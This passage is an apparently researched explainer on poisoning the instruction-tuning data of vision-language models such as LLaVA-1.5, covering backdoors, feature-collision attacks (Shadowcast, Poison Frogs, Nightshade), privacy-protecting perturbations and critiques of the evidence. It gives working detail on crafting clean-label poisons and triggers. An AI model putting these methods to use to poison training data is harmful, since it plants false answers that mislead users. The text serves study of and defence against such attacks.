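# Poisoning Visual Instruction Tuning of Vision-Language Models

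## How vision-language assistants are trained and where poisoned data enters

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, so a user can upload a photograph and ask questions about it. Examples include commercial assistants such as Gemini and openly published ones such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. Developers usually build such an assistant by combining an existing image model with an existing language model, then fine-tuning the result on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a desired response. This step is called visual instruction tuning. In a data poisoning attack, someone plants altered examples in the training set to make the finished model commit particular mistakes. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because it learns these mistakes during ordinary training. Developers gather much of their instruction data from outside sources, which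 gives attackers many places to insert altered examples.

### From a photograph to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 is an open model that can answer questions about images, such as what the glowing orange light in a photograph of a dashboard means. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Many poisoning studies attack it, probably in part because training takes only about a day on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

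The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers called features. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Imp* (2024), a paper on vision-language models small enough for phones, reports 576 feature lists per image, in a 24 by 24 grid. The connector, here a two-layer network, converts each list into a vector of the same length as the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word pieces (tokens). The 576 converted vectors join the embeddings of the question in one sequence, and the language model produces its answer from that sequence, one token at a time.

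The first LLaVA had a still simpler connector, a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced the method, wrote the image's whole path in one line:

$$H = W \cdot Z, \qquad Z = g(X)$$

Here X is the image, g the encoder, Z the features, W the connector matrix and H the vectors that reach the language model.

The language model never receives pixels, so if two photographs have the same features, every part after the encoder processes them identically, however different they look to a person. This is also true of newer models, though they refine the design. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that Qwen2.5-VL places its image vectors in the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL keeps the three parts, but its connector compresses each 2-by-2 block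 of features into one vector. Extra connectors also carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

### The training objective

Each training example is a triplet of image I, instruction x and response y. The model assigns the response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, each one conditional on the image, the instruction and the tokens before it:

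$$p(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make this probability as large as possible across the training set, which in practice means minimising the loss, −log p(y | I, x). If the desired response has three tokens and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. The update then shifts the weights to make those three tokens more likely given the same image and question. In LLaVA, only the response and the marker that ends it count toward the loss. Training recipes differ in how much weight they give long responses. *ConvCue* (2026), which adds a second image encoder to Qwen3-VL, divides the loss by the response length T so that a long description does not outweigh a one-word answer just because it is longer.

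The formula does not measure whether a response is true. If an example pairs an image of the engine light with a sentence about low fuel, the update makes that sentence more likely, just as it would a correct one. Only the rest of the data and what the model learned earlier can counteract the error.

### Which parts learn and which stay frozen

Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen (its weights unchanged) in both. In the first stage, they also froze the language model and trained only the connector, using 595,000 image–caption pairs to align image features with the word embeddings. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. LLaVA-1.5 kept the two stages, with 558,000 examples in the first and 665,000 in the second.

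A frozen encoder helps an attacker because it produces the same features for a given image before, during and after tuning. Anyone can download CLIP's encoder for free and compute what the connector will receive for that image, without knowing anything else about the training run. If the developer trains the encoder as well, its features change, and an image prepared against the old encoder may no longer produce the features the attacker intended.

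Current practice is split on whether to train the vision encoder. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still follows what it calls the standard LLaVA recipe, which freezes the encoder in both stages. *Read Before You Use* (2026) also freezes the connector and adapts only the language part of Qwen3-VL, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. InstructBLIP, an older model, tunes only its connector. By contrast, *ConvCue* trains Qwen3-VL's original encoder along with the connector and the language model. In pre-training, the Qwen team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model, including the encoder, on roughly 2.1 trillion more. Anyone who fine-tunes the released model chooses again which parts to train.

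Freezing the vision encoder makes little difference to accuracy. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) tried three versions of one staged recipe on Qwen3-VL-8B. The average over six benchmarks was 68.6% with the encoder frozen throughout, 68.4% with it trained throughout and 68.2% with a mixture of the two. Freezing takes less compute, so it will probably stay common.

### Poisons, backdoors and how to count them

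The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training set. If an attacker adds 50 poisoned image–text pairs to a developer's 3,500 clean ones, the rate is 50 out of 3,550, or 1.41%. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an attack on LLaVA-1.5 with these numbers, reports 1.42% because it divides by the clean pairs only and cuts off the last digit instead of rounding. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) divides by the whole set. The difference is trivial here, but with 200 poisoned pairs, dividing by the clean pairs gives 5.7% and dividing by the whole set gives 5.4%.

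A poisoning rate is easy to misread without the size of the training set. The instruction stage of *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) mixes two image-instruction collections of about 22 and 24 million samples. Fifty poisoned samples would be about one in a million of that mixture, and matching the small experiment's rate would take about 650,000.

A dirty-label poison has text that visibly does not match its image, such as a photograph of a sheep with a caption about an aeroplane. Anyone who looks at the pair can spot it. A clean-label poison has text that correctly describes what a person sees, and the harm sits in changes to the image too small to notice. Researchers cap those changes with a perturbation budget, ε. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey, give the usual form:

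$$\|\delta\|_{p} \le \epsilon$$

where δ is the change to the image and p selects how to measure its size. With p = ∞, the common choice for hidden changes, ε limits the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale of 255, a budget of 8 lets a value of 120 end up anywhere from 112 to 128. It does not limit how many pixels change, and usually nearly all of them do.

Some poisoned data changes how the model responds to ordinary inputs, so that, for example, any user who photographs an engine light gets the wrong answer. A backdoor changes the model's behavior only when a trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a patch in the corner of the image, a phrase in the question, or an object or situation in the scene. Even extensive testing can miss a backdoor if it never includes the trigger.

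The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 150 of 200 new photographs of engine lights draw the low-fuel answer, the rate is 75%. For a backdoor, this rate needs to be compared with the rate without the trigger, because a model may misbehave on its own. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports both. In its test of harmful requests, an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of them, so a 40% success rate on that test would be little evidence that a backdoor worked.

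Clean-task performance is the model's score on ordinary benchmarks with no trigger present. An attacker wants it unchanged, since a sudden drop would make the developer suspicious. In *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA-1.5's question-answering score falls from 76.7 to about 75.2 after poisoned training, while its captioning score rises from 106 to about 126. Both changes are measured against the model before any fine-tuning, so they mix the effect of the poisons with that of 20,000 clean examples. A captioning score also shifts when a model merely changes its style. Xu and colleagues use a better baseline, a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisons.

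*BackdoorVLM* also bears on the matter of freezing. Its experimenters put a patch trigger into LLaVA-1.5's training data at a poison rate of 5% (they drew poisons from a pool of 1,000 dialogues beside the 20,000 clean examples, which fits a count against the clean ones) and varied which parts they tuned. When the goal was a fixed refusal, the backdoor took hold wherever learning was possible:

| Parts tuned | Fixed refusal | One concept named as another | Every triggered image described as one chosen image |
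|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 99.9% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

These are success rates with the trigger present. Freezing part of the model does not prevent backdoors, but it affects which ones form easily. Attacks that swap one concept for another succeed least often when only the encoder is trained, and attacks that override the whole image succeed least often when only the language model is trained.

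### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists an attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and this distinction is useful.

The weakest attacker can only contribute data. Yang and colleagues consider someone who posts captioned images on social media and waits for a developer to collect them. This attacker does not know the model's architecture and has no control over training. *BackdoorVLM* writes the training loss as a clean term plus λ times a poisoned term. When the attacker only contributes data, λ is 1 and both terms use the same loss function, so poisoned examples are treated like any others. An attacker who controls training can raise λ, or write a special loss that plants the backdoor while keeping performance on clean tasks steady.

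The second attacker reaches victims by publishing the finished model or a part of it. Jain and colleagues point to work from 2025 in which the backdoor is in the vision encoder alone, so every assistant later built on that encoder inherits it. Developers who use the encoder can't protect themselves by inspecting their own instruction data. Success rates for the two kinds of attacker should not be ranked together, although papers often list them side by side.

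A white-box attacker has the full weights of the target model. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, so they usually craft the poisoned images on a surrogate, another available model, in the hope that the images also work on the target. Grey-box covers everything in between, and its meaning varies between papers. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for partial knowledge, such as the training data, or the architecture without its weights. Xu and colleagues use it for access to the vision encoder only. Their definition is more useful here because many assistants reuse a public encoder and leave it frozen.

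### From classifiers to assistants

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov described poisoning attacks on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in 2012. Some early attacks flipped labels to lower overall accuracy. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg presented BadNets, which tied the wrong behaviour to a visual trigger, and in 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues showed clean-label poisoning of neural networks that classify images. Later attacks targeted CLIP, which is trained without class labels. Its training pulls the features of each image toward those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch, so a mismatched pair teaches a false association. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis exploited this to attack the image encoder in a paper published in 2022. The same year, Yang and colleagues targeted image search. They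 fine-tuned CLIP on a set in which 125 pairs, 0.08% of the total, joined sheep captions to pictures of aeroplanes. An aeroplane then appeared among the top five results for 86% of new sheep captions, compared with 9% of randomly chosen captions, while ordinary retrieval barely changed.

From 2024, attacks also targeted instruction-tuned assistants. These assistants write free text, so an attacker can aim for a whole misleading explanation, while earlier attacks could only produce a wrong label or search result. Because the encoder is frozen, the false association has to form in the connector and the language model. Xu and colleagues note that instruction sets are much cleaner than the web scrapes used to train CLIP, so a sheep labelled as an aeroplane would stand out. Their poisons therefore had to be pairs that a careful reviewer would pass.

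## How an imperceptible change to an image teaches the wrong association

Xu and colleagues use a technique called feature collision to make poisoned examples that a careful reviewer would approve. The attacker alters one photograph slightly so that the vision encoder gives it nearly the same features as a different photograph. A person still sees the first photograph, but the language model receives features close to those of the second. If the accompanying text describes what the person sees, training teaches the model to associate that text with the second photograph.

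In this attack, the original concept is the thing users will later photograph, and the destination concept is what the attacker wants the model to say instead. In one experiment, the original concept is Donald Trump and the destination concept is Joe Biden, so the attacker wants the model to answer "Joe Biden" when someone uploads a photograph of Trump. However, the photographs that the attacker adds to the training set all show Biden.

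### Making one poisoned pair

The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph of Biden and needs a truthful description of it. Xu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write a caption, then had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo reword it to stress the destination concept. An accurate caption can still be useless to the attacker if it doesn't mention the destination concept. In another experiment, where that concept is healthy food, a caption for a photograph of a salad might list the vegetables without mentioning health. The reworded text says that the meal is healthy and explains why, which is still true of the salad.

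Next comes the image. The attacker picks a photograph of Trump, x_o, and looks for an altered version, x_p, of the Biden photograph, x_d:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

F is the vision encoder. The first part measures the distance between the features of the altered photograph and those of the Trump photograph, which the attacker tries to minimize. The second part keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the Biden photograph. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the full range from black to white. They collected about 200 photographs of each concept and paired them at random.

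They solved the problem with projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls "arguably the most widely used" attack of its kind. The attacker starts from the Biden photograph and at each step computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the features closer to Trump's. The attacker then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that brings the features closer. If a value leaves its permitted range, the attacker resets it to the nearest limit, a correction called "projection".

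Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 of these steps. Each step moved a pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by 0.2 in the first half of the run and by 0.1 in the second. A value of 120 can reach its upper limit of 128 after 40 steps. The remaining steps are still useful because the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the others, so a value that rose early may have to fall later. One image took about 86 seconds on a single workstation graphics card, so 50 images take a little over an hour. This search uses only the encoder, so grey-box access is enough.

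### Why such small changes are enough

It may seem odd that a change too faint to notice can turn one politician into another as far as the language model is concerned. A rough calculation helps. LLaVA-1.5 takes colour images of 336 by 336 pixels with three values per pixel, which makes 338,688 values. Suppose that one feature is just a weighted sum of these values, and that every weight has the same size w, though some are positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. All the changes now push the feature in one direction:

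$$338{,}688 \times \frac{8}{255} \times w \approx 10{,}600\,w$$

Now suppose that someone adds random noise instead, drawing each change evenly from the range between −8/255 and 8/255. Most of the pushes cancel, and the feature typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{338{,}688} \times \frac{8/255}{\sqrt{3}} \times w \approx 10\,w$$

The coordinated change is about a thousand times as effective, although neither change alters any pixel value by more than 8 steps. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made the general argument that larger images allow a larger combined effect, because they have more values to change and the limit on each value stays the same.

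The calculation somewhat overstates what an attacker can do. A real encoder is not linear, and the same pixels have to match many features at once, so the match is only approximate and takes thousands of small steps to find. But the contrast with random noise also appears in experiments. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned a later stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When they replaced their calculated changes with random ones of the same maximum size, the attack succeeded at most 2.5% of the time on any of three tasks.

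### How a true caption produces a false answer

The loss from the training formula shows what goes wrong. Write t_d for the text about Biden and q for the instruction. Since the language model receives only features, the loss on the poisoned pair is nearly the same as the loss on a different pair:

$$-\log p(t_d \mid F(x_p), q) \;\approx\; -\log p(t_d \mid F(x_o), q)$$

The left side is the loss that the developer's training run reduces, for a clean-label pair: a picture of Biden with a text about Biden. The right side is the loss for a dirty-label pair, a picture of Trump with a text about Biden, which a reviewer would throw out as mismatched. Because feature collision makes the two losses nearly equal, training on the clean-label pair changes the language model's weights in nearly the same way as training on the dirty-label pair would.

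After training, a user uploads a new, unaltered photograph of Trump. The encoder gives it features similar to those of other Trump photographs, including the ones the attacker used as targets. Training has made the model likely to produce the Biden text for such features, so it answers that the person is Joe Biden. Xu and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs of Trump that they had not used to craft the poisons. With 50 poisons, the model answered Biden more than 95% of the time.

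The attack works on new photographs because the encoder is good at grouping pictures by what they show, which is also why developers use it. If the encoder scattered photographs of the same person widely, each poison would affect only its own target photograph.

A reviewer who opens a poisoned example sees a picture of Biden and a sentence about Biden. The sentence is true, so reading it more carefully doesn't help. The faint noise in the picture might be visible next to the unaltered photograph, which the reviewer usually doesn't have. One of the published examples shows Biden in a Napoleonic uniform with a sword, and its caption describes the costume accurately. A reviewer might discard that pair as odd but would have little reason to think it was mislabeled.

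Still, the evidence that people can't spot these poisons is weaker than Xu and colleagues suggest. They print altered photographs beside the originals, and the two do look alike. But the 11 participants in their human study rated the finished models' answers and were not asked to pick poisoned examples out of a training set.

### What happens if the encoder changes

The argument so far assumes that the developer's encoder, during training, produces nearly the same features as the encoder the attacker used. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) introduced feature collision for image classifiers, and its experiments show how much the attack depends on this assumption.

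They took a large pretrained network, froze everything except its last layer, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 photographs. They added a single poison to the training set, for instance a correctly labelled photograph of a dog, altered so that its features matched those of one chosen fish. The trained classifier then classified that fish as a dog. The attack worked on all 1,099 target photographs they tried, and accuracy on other photographs fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. It also worked every time when they limited the change in each pixel value to 2 steps out of 255.

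The last layer separates the two classes with a boundary in feature space. Training had to rotate this boundary by an average of 23 degrees to put the poisoned dog on the dog side, and this put the fish with the same features there too. The attack's perfect score was partly due to the layer having more adjustable weights than there were training photographs, which let it fit every example. Shafahi and colleagues say that one shouldn't expect 100% in general. Their attacker also chose the exact target photograph in advance, whereas an attack on an assistant has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen.

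They then trained every layer of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, and a single poisoned image failed. The poison was an image of a frog whose features, before training, overlapped with those of an aeroplane image. During training the early layers changed, and the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of other frogs while the aeroplane's stayed where they were. This is to be expected, because the image is labelled "frog" but has the features of an aeroplane, and a network that can adjust its features will reduce the loss by correcting them. The attack exploits small flaws in the encoder, and training the encoder on the poison repairs them.

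Shafahi and colleagues could still make the attack work, but they needed about 50 poisons and had to blend a copy of the target image into each one at 30% opacity, so that the poison kept some visual content in common with the target. This made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. A 30% overlay can shift a pixel value by up to 76 steps out of 255, far more than the 8 that Xu and colleagues allow.

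If these results carry over to vision-language models, feature collision should be strong when the developer freezes the encoder and should weaken as the encoder learns. How quickly it weakens is hard to predict from a small classifier, since a short fine-tuning run may barely change a large encoder. Some tuning methods also keep the encoder close to where it started. For example, LDIFS, one of several methods compared in *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), penalises drift from CLIP's original features. The penalty is meant to preserve what CLIP has learned, but it would probably keep the collision in place too.

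Most of the reward models that score pictures when developers train image generators on human preferences have the same weakness as assistants, because they also rely on frozen or partly frozen encoders such as CLIP. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) uses feature collision to poison these reward models.

The attack is harder when the attacker's encoder differs from the developer's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) treated feature collision as reliable only against a network the attacker has a copy of. Even with the right encoder, feature collision can fail under another kind of training. Jian and Yang tried it in preference training on Qwen3-VL-2B, and its success rate was 12.5% at best.

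### The same trick in image generators

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to models that generate images from text prompts. The attack takes a photograph of a dog with a caption about a dog, and alters the photograph until its features match those of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pairs generates a cat when prompted for a dog.

The poisoned pairs have the same structure as those in the attack on LLaVA, with text that matches the visible picture and features that belong to something else. The attacks look like opposites because the trained models are used in opposite directions. A generator goes from text to picture, so it produces a cat when prompted with "dog", whereas an assistant goes from picture to text, so the same kind of pair would lead it to call cats dogs.

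Shan and colleagues also limit the change to the image differently:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \|F(x_p) - F(x_c)\|_2^2 + \alpha \, \max\big(0, \; \text{LPIPS}(x_p, x_d) - b\big)$$

Here x_d is the dog photograph, x_p its altered version and x_c the cat picture. LPIPS measures how different two images look to a person. The second term is zero while the visible difference stays under the budget b, then rises at a rate set by α. The change to any single pixel has no fixed cap. Altering an image took 94 seconds on average, close to the figure for LLaVA.

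Shan and colleagues first moved the features with the perturbations of Glaze, an earlier tool that protects artists from having their style copied. This took about 800 poisoned images, hardly better than simply putting the wrong captions on pictures, while Nightshade needed about 100. Most of the improvement seems to come from making the poisons more consistent with one another. Shan and colleagues used the image generator itself to produce plain, typical cats as targets, and chose captions that centred on the word "dog", so every poison pushed the weights in the same direction. Natural examples vary much more, and their effects partly cancel out. Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to their texts, but their target images are ordinary photographs from the web, so a more uniform set might make their attack stronger.

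The effect of poisons depends mainly on how many clean examples of the same concept the training set contains. In a popular training set of 600 million images, only about 0.1% of the captions mention dogs, and most concepts are much rarer. When Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch, attacks succeeded on average once the poisons amounted to 2% of the clean data related to the targeted concept, whatever else the training set contained. If assistants behave the same way, 50 poisons about an obscure warning light could matter even in a collection of millions, and the overall poison rate would be a poor measure of the danger. The LLaVA experiments do not test this, because they all used the same 3,500 clean pairs.

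The damage also spreads to related words. With 100 poisoned samples aimed at one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on that concept and 76% on the most closely related ones, such as "puppy" for "dog". It succeeded 5% of the time on distant concepts, which is within an unpoisoned model's normal error range.

Shan and colleagues intended this attack for artists to use. Someone who doesn't want companies to train on their pictures can post altered versions, and a company that ignores a request not to collect them risks damaging its model. The team released Nightshade as a desktop app, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

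### Poisoning one's own photographs

The same idea can protect privacy. In *DP2-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider a stranger who collects photographs that a person has posted online, captions them with the person's name, and fine-tunes a vision-language model on them. Anyone can then give the model a new photograph of the person and ask who it is, and perhaps also who their partner is or which car they own. The paper's test set has ten people in each of seven settings, such as family and work, with about 25 photographs per person. After fine-tuning on unprotected photographs, LLaVA-1.5 identified the person in 94% of new ones.

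To prevent this, the owner alters the photographs before posting them. Feature collision needs a second picture as a target, but here any wrong place in feature space will do, so Miao and colleagues simply push each photograph as far as possible from its own original features. They measure the features after the connector, in the form the language model receives. Let c be the cosine similarity between the altered and the original features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite ones. Leaving out a rescaling and a tiny constant, the quantity they minimise comes to

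$$e^{10c} - \log\frac{1-c}{2}$$

Both terms fall as c falls, so minimizing either one lowers c, but they matter at different stages. While the altered photograph still resembles the original, the first term is large (about 22,000 at c = 1) and supplies nearly all of the gradient. Once c drops below roughly −0.25, the first term is almost flat, and the second keeps moving the features toward the opposite direction. The search runs 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, again with a pixel budget of 8/255. It also blurs, crops and resizes the image at random so that the protection survives some ordinary editing.

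A model that trains on the protected photographs learns to connect the name with features that no normal photograph of the person has. When someone later uploads a normal photograph, the name should not come up. The table gives the share of new photographs for which the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 still revealed the person's identity:

| Share of photographs protected | General requests for a description | Direct questions about the person |
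|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 7.2% |

The method works very well when every photograph is protected. When only 80% are protected, the model still identifies the person at least half the time, because it can learn the face from the remaining fifth. This is a serious limit in practice, since most people already have unprotected photographs online and can't withdraw them. A person who wants to stay unknown has to alter nearly every picture, whereas the attack on LLaVA succeeded with poisons that made up under 2% of the training data.

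The stranger can also try to clean the photographs. When all of them were protected, heavy JPEG compression raised the identification rate for general requests from 2.1% to 24.4%. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and has a generative model remove it, raised the rate to 28.2%, and a strong blur raised it to 32.4%. Some of the increase from blurring may not reflect recognition, because Miao and colleagues noticed that the model then tended to repeat what it had memorised whatever picture it received. All three rates remain far below 94%, but a one-in-four chance of exposure may still be too high for someone relying on the protection.

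Miao and colleagues report similar protection for two other models, with identification rates of 3.1% for Qwen-VL and 5.2% for MiniGPT-v2 on general requests. But they altered the photographs separately for each model, using that model's encoder and connector. Someone posting a photograph has to choose one version without knowing which model a stranger will fine-tune, and these results don't establish how well a photograph altered to protect against LLaVA would protect against Qwen-VL.

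## Misidentified people and objects, and persuasive misinformation

A poisoned assistant can misidentify Donald Trump when a user simply uploads his photograph and asks who it shows. Xu and colleagues contrast this with jailbreaking, in which a user crafts a prompt to get forbidden output from a model. Most people never try that, so jailbreaks don't affect them, but a false association can mislead anyone who asks about the subject. The researchers' attack, Shadowcast, has two forms. A label attack makes the model give something the wrong name, and a persuasion attack makes it describe something misleadingly, with supporting reasons.

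### The four tasks

The victim is a developer who fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 photographs with detailed descriptions. The attacker adds between 5 and 200 poisons, all aimed at one false answer. With 50 poisons, the model sees 3,550 examples once each, in batches of 128. Training therefore takes only about 28 updates, and an average batch contains about two poisons.

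Xu and colleagues tried four false answers:

| Photographs at test time | What the attacker wants the model to say | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Who is this person? |
| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | What does this warning light mean? |
| Junk food | Healthy, nutritious food | Is the food in the image healthy? |
| Children playing video games | An activity good for physical health | Is this activity good for physical health? |

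The researchers gathered photographs from Google's image search, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and set aside 200 photographs of each original concept for testing. The search terms for "junk food" were all about hamburgers and fries, so that concept is narrower than its name suggests.

The training examples are descriptions and don't include the questions in the table. A successful attack therefore has to generalize from descriptions like "this is a picture of Joe Biden giving a speech" to direct questions about who someone is.

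### Wrong names for people and warning lights

A label attack succeeds when the answer mentions the destination concept and leaves out the original one. This criterion is fairly strict, since an answer naming both Biden and Trump counts as a failure.

With 30 poisons, less than 1% of the training set, the success rate passed 60% on both identification tasks. With more than 50, it was over 95% for Trump and over 80% for the engine light. The margin of error for a rate of 80% on 200 photographs is five or six points, so the gap between the two tasks is probably real. A face usually fills more of a photograph than a dashboard light does, which may explain part of the gap.

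The false answers include true details. A model trained with 100 poisons produced the same sentence for two different photographs of Trump, identifying him as the current president, Joe Biden, dressed in a suit and tie. In one dashboard photograph, the light was the word "CHECK" in orange. The poisoned model's response included the correct colour and the false statement that the car would need refuelling soon.

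The engine-light attack succeeds less often than the Trump attack but seems more dangerous. Most people who photograph Trump know who he is and would notice the mistake. A driver who asks about a warning light usually doesn't know what it means, and might fill the tank and keep driving with a failing engine.

The attack remained effective when Xu and colleagues reworded the question. They tried three wordings for each task, none of them used in training. This fits the mechanism, because the poisons tie the false answer to the image's features, which don't change with the wording.

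Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the attack either. The poisoned models scored about 56 on VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and between 59 and 60 on GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday scenes. A model trained without poisons scored at the same level. This is expected, since a benchmark with few or no pictures of engine lights can't measure errors about them.

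On the other hand, a developer who thought to test the right subject would find the problem almost at once. With a success rate of 95%, one photograph of Trump would probably be enough. A label attack affects every user who asks about the subject, so any of them can discover and report it.

The test sets contain only photographs of the four original concepts, so they can't show whether the poisoning affects other concepts. A model that calls Trump "Joe Biden" might also call other politicians in suits "Joe Biden". When Nightshade poisoned image generators, the errors did spread to closely related concepts, and VizWiz and GQA probably wouldn't detect that kind of spread.

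The 3,500 clean examples probably include few pictures of Trump or dashboard lights that could counteract the poisons. Xu and colleagues found that the attack mostly survived cropping and JPEG compression of the training images, but the same method had a success rate of zero in a later benchmark.

### Descriptions that argue for a false conclusion

The persuasion attack uses poisons made in the same way, but with longer texts. For the video-game task, the visible photographs show children doing physical activities such as football. The texts say that this is good for the children's health and, where it fits, that they are focused and enjoying themselves. Focus and enjoyment fit a child holding a game controller equally well, which probably helps the false answer sound natural.

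The published answers show two different kinds of error. Asked about a hamburger and fries, one poisoned model said that the meal was healthy because it consisted of fresh vegetables, including tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. It mentioned broccoli when asked about a similar photograph. In these answers the model misidentified the food, much as it would under a label attack, but it also gave a longer answer with an argument about vitamins based on vegetables that weren't there.

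One of the video-game answers is more troubling. It correctly describes the child as playing a video game, but continues with claims that games improve coordination and reflexes and can be a way to exercise. It even includes advice to balance screen time with other activities. Looking at the photograph again wouldn't expose the error, because the error is in the judgement rather than the description of the picture.

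Even the crude version of the attack, which a sighted user could catch by seeing that there's no broccoli next to the fries, could mislead a blind user who photographs a meal and asks about it. VizWiz exists because blind people ask such questions.

### How much of the persuasion comes from the poison

Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge, because a search for a fixed phrase would miss answers that call food good for you without using the words "healthy food". They gave it the question and the answer, without the image, and asked for a yes or no on whether the dialogue described the food as healthy or the activity as beneficial.

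To check the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, people answered the same yes-or-no question for 270 answers per task and agreed with it 99% of the time. The judge is therefore reliable at detecting whether an answer makes the claim. It doesn't assess whether the claim is convincing, so an answer claiming that a plate of fries contains cucumbers counts as a full success.

For the persuasion tasks on LLaVA-1.5, Xu and colleagues plot success rate against poison rate. They call the results a clear demonstration but give no success rates in the text. They also poisoned MiniGPT-v2, another open assistant, with images made using its own encoder, and report a success rate of over 50% on all four tasks with about 50 poisons.

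On the video-game task, LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already called the activity good for physical health on about half of the test images, so the attack's success rate includes answers that the poison did not cause. Suppose a poisoned model gives that answer for 180 of the 200 images. The reported success rate would be 90%, but the clean model would have given the same answer for about 100 of the 200, so the poison would account for only about 80. If MiniGPT-v2 also starts near one half, a rate just over 50% would not be evidence of an attack.

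Xu and colleagues instead take the 50% baseline to mean that the model was neutral on the question, and that the attack can therefore change a model's answers even when they favor neither side. That may be true, but shifting answers that are already wrong half the time is easier than reversing a firm correct answer. The published clean answers about hamburgers are firmly negative, so the junk-food task is probably the better test of the attack.

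### What the human ratings measured

People also rated the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the image. Eleven participants completed 18 surveys of 30 answers each. For each task, the answers came from three versions of LLaVA-1.5: a clean one, one with 50 poisons and one with 100.

The poisoned models' answers stayed coherent. They also stayed relevant, apart from a small drop for junk food, as one would expect if the model describes salad while the rater looks at fries. Coherence ratings could not reflect this mismatch because participants rated coherence without considering the image, so "Yes, this is healthy because it contains fresh vegetables" would be coherent even if the image showed fries.

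Xu and colleagues also write that the answers subtly mislead users, but their study didn't measure this. They didn't ask participants how healthy they thought the meal was, before or after reading the answer. They also told participants that the survey was about poisoned models and named the target concept for each answer, so the participants were not unsuspecting users. Measuring persuasion would require showing the poisoned answer to some people and the clean answer to others, without mentioning poisoning, and comparing what they then believe about the photograph.

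The study is also small, which isn't apparent from the 99% figure. Three people assessed each version of the model on each task, but each saw a different set of 30 answers, so we can't tell whether two people would rate the same answer alike. There is good evidence that poisoning can make a model state a false claim fluently, but none yet that people would believe the claim.

### Choosing which concepts to confuse

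*MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in earlier attacks, which picked their concepts and examples at random. Poorly chosen poisons may have little effect once a developer mixes them with many clean examples. MP-Nav (Multimodal Poison Navigator) is an add-on that chooses the concepts and examples before another attack creates the poisons. It looks for two concepts with similar meanings, then selects robust examples of them to alter.

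Similar concepts should help the attack because their features are probably closer together, so an altered image's features have less distance to move within the limit on pixel changes. The confusion may also be harder to notice. A summary of *MP-Nav* for general readers gives the example of a model that mistakes one medicine for another, which is a more believable and more harmful error than mistaking a sheep for an aeroplane.

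The choice of examples matters because consistent poisons reinforce one another, as Nightshade's plain, typical cats did. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, a paper on filtering poisoned data, express this for any layer of the model that multiplies its input by a matrix:

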